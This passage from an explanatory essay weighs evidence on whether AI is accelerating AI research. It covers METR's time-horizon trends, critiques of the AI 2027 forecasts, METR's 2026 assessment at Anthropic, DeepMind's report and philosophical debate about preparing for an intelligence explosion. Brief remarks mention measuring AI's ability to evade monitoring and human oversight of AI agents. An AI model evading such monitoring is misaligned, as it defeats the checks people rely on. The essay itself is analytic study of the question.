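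However, that average combined measures as different as data centre construction, benchmark scores and revenue. The team estimated at the time that AI's boost to software research was only about 17% of what the scenario required. An intelligence explosion depends on that boost much more than on the number of data centres.

### The time-horizon trend

AI 2027 bases the date of the superhuman coder partly on METR's measurements of task length. METR times skilled professionals on software tasks and estimates the time for tasks it hasn't measured. It has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

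A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon also implies an even chance of success across two-hour tasks overall, not on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

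The tasks are also better defined than most work, with clear instructions and results a computer can score. METR times professionals who don't know the project beforehand, so the horizon corresponds to what a new contractor could do in that time. An employee who knew the code would often be faster.

In January 2026 METR re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling times below come from METR (2026). The last column extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes in late 2025, to tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

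| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Year-long tasks at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | Mid-2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | Late 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | End of 2027 |

The choice of period alone moves the date by two and a half years. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the recent pace will probably not last. It attributes the pace to AI companies moving computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. The companies can keep moving it quickly only until reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of their spending, which the article expects to happen in 2026 or 2027.

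Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equal increases in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading systems' horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from how little task difficulty increases over that range.

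Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for these errors in various ways changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half. But an error by a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which at recent rates would shift a projected date by only four or five months.

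A more serious problem is that METR began to run out of difficult tasks. In the January set, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By then, judging whether AI could do a year's work meant extending the curve well past the point where anyone could measure it.

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and includes longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but AI did worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.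 The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This is evidence that research taste lags behind coding, although designing tests is only one kind of research. The evidence bears directly on the part of *AI 2027* in which superhuman coders become superhuman researchers.

### titotal's objections

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the models behind the scenario's dates. One of these models extended METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a version of this model in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last.

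If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (4.05 months, then 3.65), infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. As in Solomonoff's toy model, this date depends only on the doubling times. The curve would reach infinity on the same day even if AI systems in 2025 had managed only tasks that take a person a nanosecond.

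Another 40% went to a version the forecasters called exponential, but growth in this version accelerated too, because they assumed that AI would speed up AI research. titotal ran the speed-up equation backwards and found it implied that AI progress was already more than 50% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%.

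titotal also fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past almost equally well. One became infinite by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months by then.

The forecasters' preferred model began with the date when AI would reach a top score on a set of research engineering problems. They had published a curve fitted to past scores, but titotal found that the code did not use it and instead used dates the forecasters had chosen. The forecasters replied that the curve had informed their choices.

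Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They withdrew one of their arguments for accelerating growth and agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent a typical run of their model. They still thought accelerating growth was plausible, because going from hundred-year tasks to thousand-year tasks might be much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They said that even without accelerating growth, the model gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

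The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the modelling by arguing that the future of AI is much less well understood than the things physicists model, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. This is a fair defence of building the model, but titotal had shown that its dates came largely from the forecasters' judgements. Many readers who already trusted those judgements probably became much more confident after seeing the graphs, though the graphs gave them little reason to.

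The authors' later changes bear this out. In July 2025 they corrected the model, which moved its median date for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half. That December they replaced it with the one in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which also considers cruder methods, such as extending the growth of AI companies' revenue until it reaches $100 trillion a year, around the end of 2031. By August 2026 they had stopped relying mainly on time horizons and gave most weight to how much faster AI makes engineers work, partly because nobody knew what time horizon would amount to automating a software engineer's job.

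### How the dates moved

Lifland reports the authors' median forecasts for when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually every intellectual task.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between 2021 and April 2025 Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row, and Kokotajlo did much the same between 2018 and 2022. Forecasters should revise when evidence arrives, but if they can guess the direction of their next revision, they should already have moved further that way. The two men's later revisions went in both directions. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028.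 The term means an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The largest recent change to the forecast came on 10 November 2026, days after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

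They supported this with several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on recent data from one company, including its employees' estimates of their own productivity.

Their full model had not predicted anything like METR's result, which they took to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and these had a median date of February 2027. But if a model gives a 4% chance to something that happens, the model may be wrong, and the few runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for errors and reached no strong conclusion.

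The post's subtitle is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but its forecasts are probabilities that assume nobody deliberately slows AI down. A reader who remembers only the subtitle will mistake a conditional prediction for an unconditional forecast, as some readers of the original scenario did.

### Does skill on near questions transfer?

The authors offered Kokotajlo's record as a reason to take the scenario seriously. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. According to the AI Futures Project, he correctly predicted the rise of chain-of-thought, in which models reason in text before answering, as well as US controls on chip exports to China and training runs costing $100 million. He also foresaw that companies would get better results by using more computing power when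 a model answers. The team conceded that he got many other things wrong, including overestimating how effective AI propaganda would be.

The list is impressive, but the authors chose it themselves. Kurzweil scored his own predictions far higher than outside judges did, so a complete count by other people would be better evidence. The successes also mostly concerned how companies would build AI and how governments would react. They show that Kokotajlo understood the industry unusually well, which is relevant to the part of *AI 2027* set before 2027.

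The record of respected general forecasters is less encouraging. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. The specialists came closer, but both groups had thought the result very unlikely.

People who follow AI closely have kept making the same kind of mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her forecast of 14 January, which put the longest time horizon at about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Within two months, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about 5. The uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours, but she already considered her forecast much too conservative.

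These misses are a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI's performance on tests will improve slowly. They are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because a forecaster can predict that AI will win mathematics medals without knowing how much a million automated researchers would speed up AI research. The 2022 tournament didn't test forecasts of that speedup, and neither did most of the predictions Kokotajlo got right in 2021.

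The closest thing to a direct test is how well people forecast the speed-up of AI research itself. *AI 2027* has missed in both directions. Early in 2026 its authors judged the speed-up to be far behind their scenario, and in November five months ahead of it. Part of the swing may come from the measurements, because estimates of this speed-up are still very rough. Until they improve, nobody will have much of a track record in forecasting the quantity that matters most.

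### What AI researchers think of the argument

Surveys also capture the views of AI researchers who don't publish forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They responded in late 2023 and were about 15% of those invited. Those who judged the argument for a tenfold acceleration chose from five bands, from "quite unlikely" (0 to 20%) to "quite likely" (81 to 100%). Their typical answer was the middle band, "about even".

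The survey's forecasts also depended heavily on wording. Asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a combined forecast with a 50% chance by 2047. Asked about every occupation instead, they gave a date of 2116, 69 years later, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

In the interview study conducted in 2025, 20 of the 25 researchers considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about timing, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading companies. Company researchers may be less sceptical because they see unreleased systems, or they may have joined those companies because they already expected AI to advance quickly. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

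The newest forecasts come from individuals. Mowshowitz collected some that people revised after METR's November study, including those of Patel, Christiano and the *AI 2027* team, who all now expect very powerful AI sooner. He noted that many sceptics remain. People who have just changed their minds are more likely to announce it than people who haven't, so a list like this can exaggerate how far opinion has moved. Asking a new random sample of researchers the survey's old question would measure the change better.

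## METR's 2026 study of Anthropic: measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

In November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates earlier because of one study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI models about twice as fast as before. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. If both claims are right, the feedback loop that Good imagined has begun to affect the pace of progress at a leading company. METR based the first claim on rough measurements and the second largely on evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish.

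### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, staffing, AI use, and training compute (the computing power used to train a model). It took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

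The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. A company can use a model in its own research before releasing it, so METR placed these models on the timeline at the date most employees gained access. METR worked only from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the scores Anthropic provided.

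### The capability index and the baseline

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI, to compare models over time. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index combines many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a method that examiners also use to compare students who sat different tests. The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, choosing the values that best fit the results. The further a model's ability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, the better the model does on it. Not every model has to be run on every benchmark, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap.

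METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each tripling of algorithmic efficiency corresponds to about 7 points on Epoch's index. If that also holds for Anthropic's version, going from 7 points a year to 14 means that the yearly gain in efficiency goes from threefold to ninefold.

Progress was already fast during the baseline period. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. A further doubling is therefore more impressive than a doubling of the 2022 or 2023 pace would be. But the 2024 speed-up was almost as large, and it happened when AI systems did little of the research.

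### How firm is the doubling?

METR's estimates cover a wide range.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of the team, using all the evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

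According to Brinsa, the 95% interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. More data of the same kind might therefore narrow the interval without settling which assumption is right.

The choice matters because of the problem of scale that Chalmers conceded. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has points that always represent the same amount of improvement. Suppose the best model gains 10 points in one year and 19 in the next. If a point near the top of the index represents only half as much improvement as a point lower down, the second year's gain equals 9.5 of the lower points, so progress has not accelerated.

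METR could not choose between two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could exaggerate the change.

The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Choosing a research direction is one such task. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

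Even with these doubts, every row of the table is above 1. Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks probably sped up, but it is much less certain that the pace doubled.

### How much of the increase is due to AI?

Training compute was already growing before any acceleration, so it could explain one only if it had begun to grow faster. METR checked Anthropic's internal data and said it could "confidently" rule this out. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, later gave this conclusion some public support in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, that public estimates had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capability.

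Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with help from AI they now tried far more. METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase.

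This percentage is AI's share of the increase in pace. If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original. AI therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (2 ÷ 1.2), the figure the AI Futures Project used in its November forecast. If AI supplied only half the increase, it made progress about 1.3 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.5).

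Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also use computing power to run experiments. If AI lets researchers propose many more experiments, the company has a strong incentive to buy the chips to run them. In one model that Tadepalli uses, the pace of software progress is proportional to

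labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labour and experiment compute both rise fourfold, software progress becomes four times as fast. The extra labour alone would make it 2.1 times as fast, and the extra compute alone 1.9 times. Nearly half of the gain therefore comes from the extra compute and should not be credited to AI.

AI arguably caused the purchase of the chips, since the company would have had less use for them otherwise. That is a reasonable way to explain why progress sped up. But the need for chips matters when asking whether software alone could set off an explosion, because a loop that needs more chips at every step is much slower and more expensive than one that doesn't.

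Data on how Anthropic divides its computing power would help to settle this, since it bears directly on Tadepalli's argument. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a measure of this allocation, along with measures of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee the actions of AI agents.

### Productive researchers and faster progress

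In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster the company's most capable internal model made them at their own work. The average was about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In a May report on its own survey, METR (2026) had said that the most severe problem with such surveys is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

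Records of code are more objective but also hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that each line was as useful as before and that the code was no more verbose. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase shrinks to fourfold. Kwa presented the conclusion as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed.

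How could researchers work 12 times faster while the company progresses only twice as fast? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows that the two numbers may be compatible. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the redacted evidence. She reasoned backwards from the doubling:

1. Capability grows through both better software and more training compute. Suppose software used to contribute 60% of the pace and compute 40%. If compute keeps contributing 40, software has to go from 60 to 160 to double the total, an increase of about 2.7 times. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3.
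2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute follows its old trend, software progress rises only with the square root of labour. Researchers' labour must then be 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

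Her result is close to the 12 that the staff reported, but both numbers are so uncertain that the agreement is weak evidence. Tadepalli's argument also changes the second step. If experiment compute rises as much as labour, tripling both can triple the speed of software progress, so researchers don't need to be anywhere near 9 times as productive.

### A faster pace or a growing one

An intelligence explosion requires progress to speed up repeatedly. Suppose scores on the index used to rise by 10 points a year. An unusually good model might add an extra 10 points once, after which scores would go back to rising by 10 a year. A useful tool might permanently raise the pace to 20 points a year. In a loop that keeps speeding up, the pace might reach 20 one year, 40 the next and 80 the year after. All three add 20 points in the first year, so that year's total can't distinguish between them.

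METR thought the scores of the newest unreleased models made a lasting increase more plausible than a single jump. METR did not show that the pace would keep rising, which depends on the returns exponent. It found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence that the loop could continue, but researchers may not notice a bottleneck until they reach it.

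Anthropic's AI research also still needed people. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

Cotra wrote in the subtitle of her post that, on a "naive extrapolation", superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. The third step of her calculation shows that this condition is demanding, because AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its present pace. For the acceleration to compound, the help has to grow faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a similar extrapolation and expects the worst if it holds, but notes that the estimates could be wrong or progress could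 hit a bottleneck.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post from earlier in 2026, shows how quickly such extrapolations reach extreme values. It considers a hypothetical in which the time horizon of AI systems doubles every month from 87 hours. After seven doublings, it would pass 11,000 hours, or more than five working years, by the end of 2026. The author didn't think this was likely.

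### What redacted evidence can support

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". According to Cotra, the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking AI now causes most of the acceleration.

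Readers can treat METR's verdict as they would an expert witness's. Suppose a reader thinks METR would have attributed most of the acceleration to AI with a probability of 60% if AI had caused most of it, and 20% if it had not. That verdict would then have a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise the reader's probability that AI caused most of the acceleration from 25% to 50%. Someone who could examine the data might change their estimate much more, in either direction.

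The verdict deserves some weight because METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and had criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that AI would automate research and development. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. The report's staff survey was small and coarsely worded, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the company had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

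Anthropic could decline METR's requests for data and redact the result. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A reputation for rapid progress might please investors, but evidence of runaway progress might worry them, so it is hard to say which findings the company would prefer. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

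Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the argument. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. For now, the public has figures on the acceleration itself, but only METR's informed opinion about how much of it AI caused.

### Anthropic's threshold as a resolution criterion

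Before the study appeared, Anthropic had defined what would count as AI dramatically accelerating its progress. According to Cotra's summary of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, the definition requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

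This threshold is much better than a promise to act when progress becomes "very fast", because it includes a number, a baseline and a cause. People have still disagreed about whether Anthropic has crossed it.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered improvement. Anthropic expressed even less confidence in the private version of the report, where its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR considered "roughly two" more informative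 than "less than two", and said that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main study, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Days later, after reading METR's study and the policy, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

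All three positions are compatible with much the same evidence. When the best estimate is about 2, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is close to one half, however wide the interval around the estimate. A true figure of 2.03 would meet the condition and 1.97 would not, although the difference between them is unimportant.

The wording of Anthropic's threshold leaves further room for dispute. It concerns "overall" capabilities, while METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so someone could accept the doubling and still say that the threshold had not been crossed. "Observe or expect" makes the threshold easier to cross, because Anthropic only has to expect the pace to double. "Plausibly attributable" doesn't specify how much of the increase AI has to cause. METR's guess of 80% would probably satisfy anyone, but Tadepalli's estimate of less than half might not, particularly since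 he attributes much of the increase to another input.

Anthropic could remove most of this ambiguity by specifying in advance the index, the method of analysis, and how probable a doubling has to be before it counts. It could also let an outside organisation decide.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

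FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, notes that DeepMind's documentation for the model lists its thresholds for automating and for accelerating machine-learning research as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 31% chance that DeepMind will report crossing one of them by the end of 2027. This forecast will be easy to score, but it covers only what DeepMind reports, which could differ from what is happening inside the company.

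Anthropic also reported in August that AI was writing a large majority of the code merged into its production systems. AI was thus writing most of the code at two companies, but only one saw a speed-up. The share of code written by AI is therefore poor evidence of acceleration, although people often cite it as a sign that an intelligence explosion is near.

In an interview published the following month, on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead emphasised recursive self-improvement, which he described as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), which reported his remarks, uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

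This need not contradict the October report. AI could be doing a lot of useful work while the pace stays the same, if problems are getting harder. The company may also have learned something new in the weeks between. But Kavukcuoglu was describing what had contributed to progress, and he gave no rate or baseline in the reported remarks. The October report is better evidence about acceleration because it addresses that question and includes a measured trend.

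DeepMind's result doesn't refute METR's either, because the companies use different internal indexes and may use AI differently in their research. But it does weaken the argument from Anthropic's acceleration to an industry-wide one. For the industry as a whole, METR's figure of 1.4 is probably a better guide than 1.9.

### Naam's objection from real work

Ramez Naam argued in September that AI progress was not accelerating. In November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) examined the gap between benchmarks and the work AI does inside companies. He used newly published data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that their AI systems complete with 80% success, and compared these lengths with those expected from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The expected lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Lengths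 taken from the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times too long for both.

These are large errors, but a factor of 33 is only about five doublings. If the lengths double every three to four months, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by 15 to 20 months.

Naam's more serious point is that the gap is widening. Between June and October, the length of tasks AI completed inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmarks or *AI 2027* would suggest. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and extrapolations from benchmarks will be wrong about the speed of progress as well as its present level. Four months is a short period, though, and the mix of tasks employees give to AI may have changed. People tend to try harder tasks as their tools improve, which could hide some of the progress.

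In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research, or the wider consequences. Naam's data and METR's own caveat about messy tasks support this warning. AI could be improving twice as fast at tasks a computer can grade and hardly any faster at the rest. Whether that is enough for an explosion depends on how much of AI research consists of each kind of task. Dwarkesh Patel thinks much of the field can be automated because it has good measures of success, but Naam's figures come from everyday work at the companies doing that research.

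### Which measure of progress?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's trend in pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan replied in a note on 4 December, publishing Anthropic's own curve but arguing that loss misses too much to serve as the only measure.

In one of his examples, according to oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. In another, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored only 137 on the index, while o3 scored 149. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss.

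Conversely, an index could speed up even if broader abilities improved no faster than before. Companies apply reinforcement learning most easily to tasks with answers that a computer can check, and many benchmarks consist of such tasks, so more effort on that kind of training could make the index rise faster. METR's redacted evidence may have helped it judge whether this happened, but outsiders can't tell from the index alone.

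Loss has other weaknesses. Companies can shift it by changing the training data or the format of the test. Each company also measures it with its own code, so only the slopes of the curves can be compared. Kaplan offered to share data with OpenAI and others, and he wants companies to track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. If Anthropic and Google DeepMind measured that speed-up in the same way, the results would show whether they are progressing differently or only using different scales.

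## Preparing without predicting: the "if and then" dispute and the 2026 proposals to slow AI

Governments may have to act before AI companies agree on how to measure the speed of their research. Some writers therefore ask them to prepare for an intelligence explosion without claiming that one will happen. This can be sensible, since people insure their houses without predicting a fire, but it can also be a way of making a forecast without having to defend it. Philosophers argued about this problem nearly twenty years ago in debates about nanotechnology.

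### How the "if" drops out

In *If and Then* (2007), the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised ethicists who debated technologies for making people immortal or connecting minds to machines. He objected to statements that start with a possible technology and continue with a consequence that demands immediate attention. The technology seems inevitable by the end of the sentence, so that "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

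One of Nordmann's examples is that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. He accepted this conditional as true and legitimate, but he thought enthusiasts had shortened it into the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder. That claim implies a duty to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed.

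The same thing can happen with an intelligence explosion. "If AI systems could improve themselves without human help, governments might have only months to respond" is a conditional prediction. Anyone who goes from this to forecasting that governments have only months to respond needs evidence that AI systems will soon be able to improve themselves this way.

Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is scarce and that people shouldn't waste it. While ethicists discussed machines that might someday read thoughts, doctors were already using electrodes deep in patients' brains to change their movements and moods. He contrasted these debates with the response to global warming. Politicians and the public first became convinced that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. A warning that the sea would submerge the Netherlands if the trend continued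 led people to ask whether it would continue.

One of Nordmann's targets was Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, so it is important to consider the possibility that people will build intelligent machines by then. Nordmann replied that being unsure whether something is impossible is no reason to treat it as likely. He was right about the inference, since the same reasoning would support telepathy equally well. Human-level AI by 2050 nevertheless seems much less incredible in 2026 than it did when they wrote.

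Nordmann did accept some extrapolations. He thought people could recognise the reasonable ones by checking, for example, whether someone is now funding research based on that vision of the future. AI companies are paying for research on automating AI research, so by his test the feedback loop is a fair subject for debate. He would presumably want the debate to focus more on the companies' present plans and promises than on life after superintelligence. He also did not object to thought experiments such as Descartes's deceiving demon, because philosophers learn from them without believing them.

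### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that ethicists should concentrate on whatever does most to maximise what is valuable, whether or not the issue is current or likely to arise. Under cost-benefit analysis, preparing for a highly unlikely outcome is justified if the outcome would be bad enough. She also thought that avoiding speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance.

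Roache had a good answer to the point about scarcity. If attention is scarce, people have to rank the claims on it, and a sensible ranking considers the stakes. A 5% chance of losing 1,000 lives is an expected loss of 50, which is worse than a certain loss of 10. But this calculation needs a probability, and Nordmann complained that speculative ethicists often don't estimate one. Someone could consistently accept both arguments by requiring people who warn of an unlikely disaster to say roughly how unlikely it is.

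A later defence of speculation, *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, gives three reasons that don't depend on probabilities. Speculation can bring out values that people might otherwise ignore, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and let people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. These are good reasons to discuss a hypothetical, but they would not justify spending billions of dollars on it.

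### Two papers that ask readers to prepare

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, opens with the forecast that there is now "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. That phrase could mean 10% or 60%.

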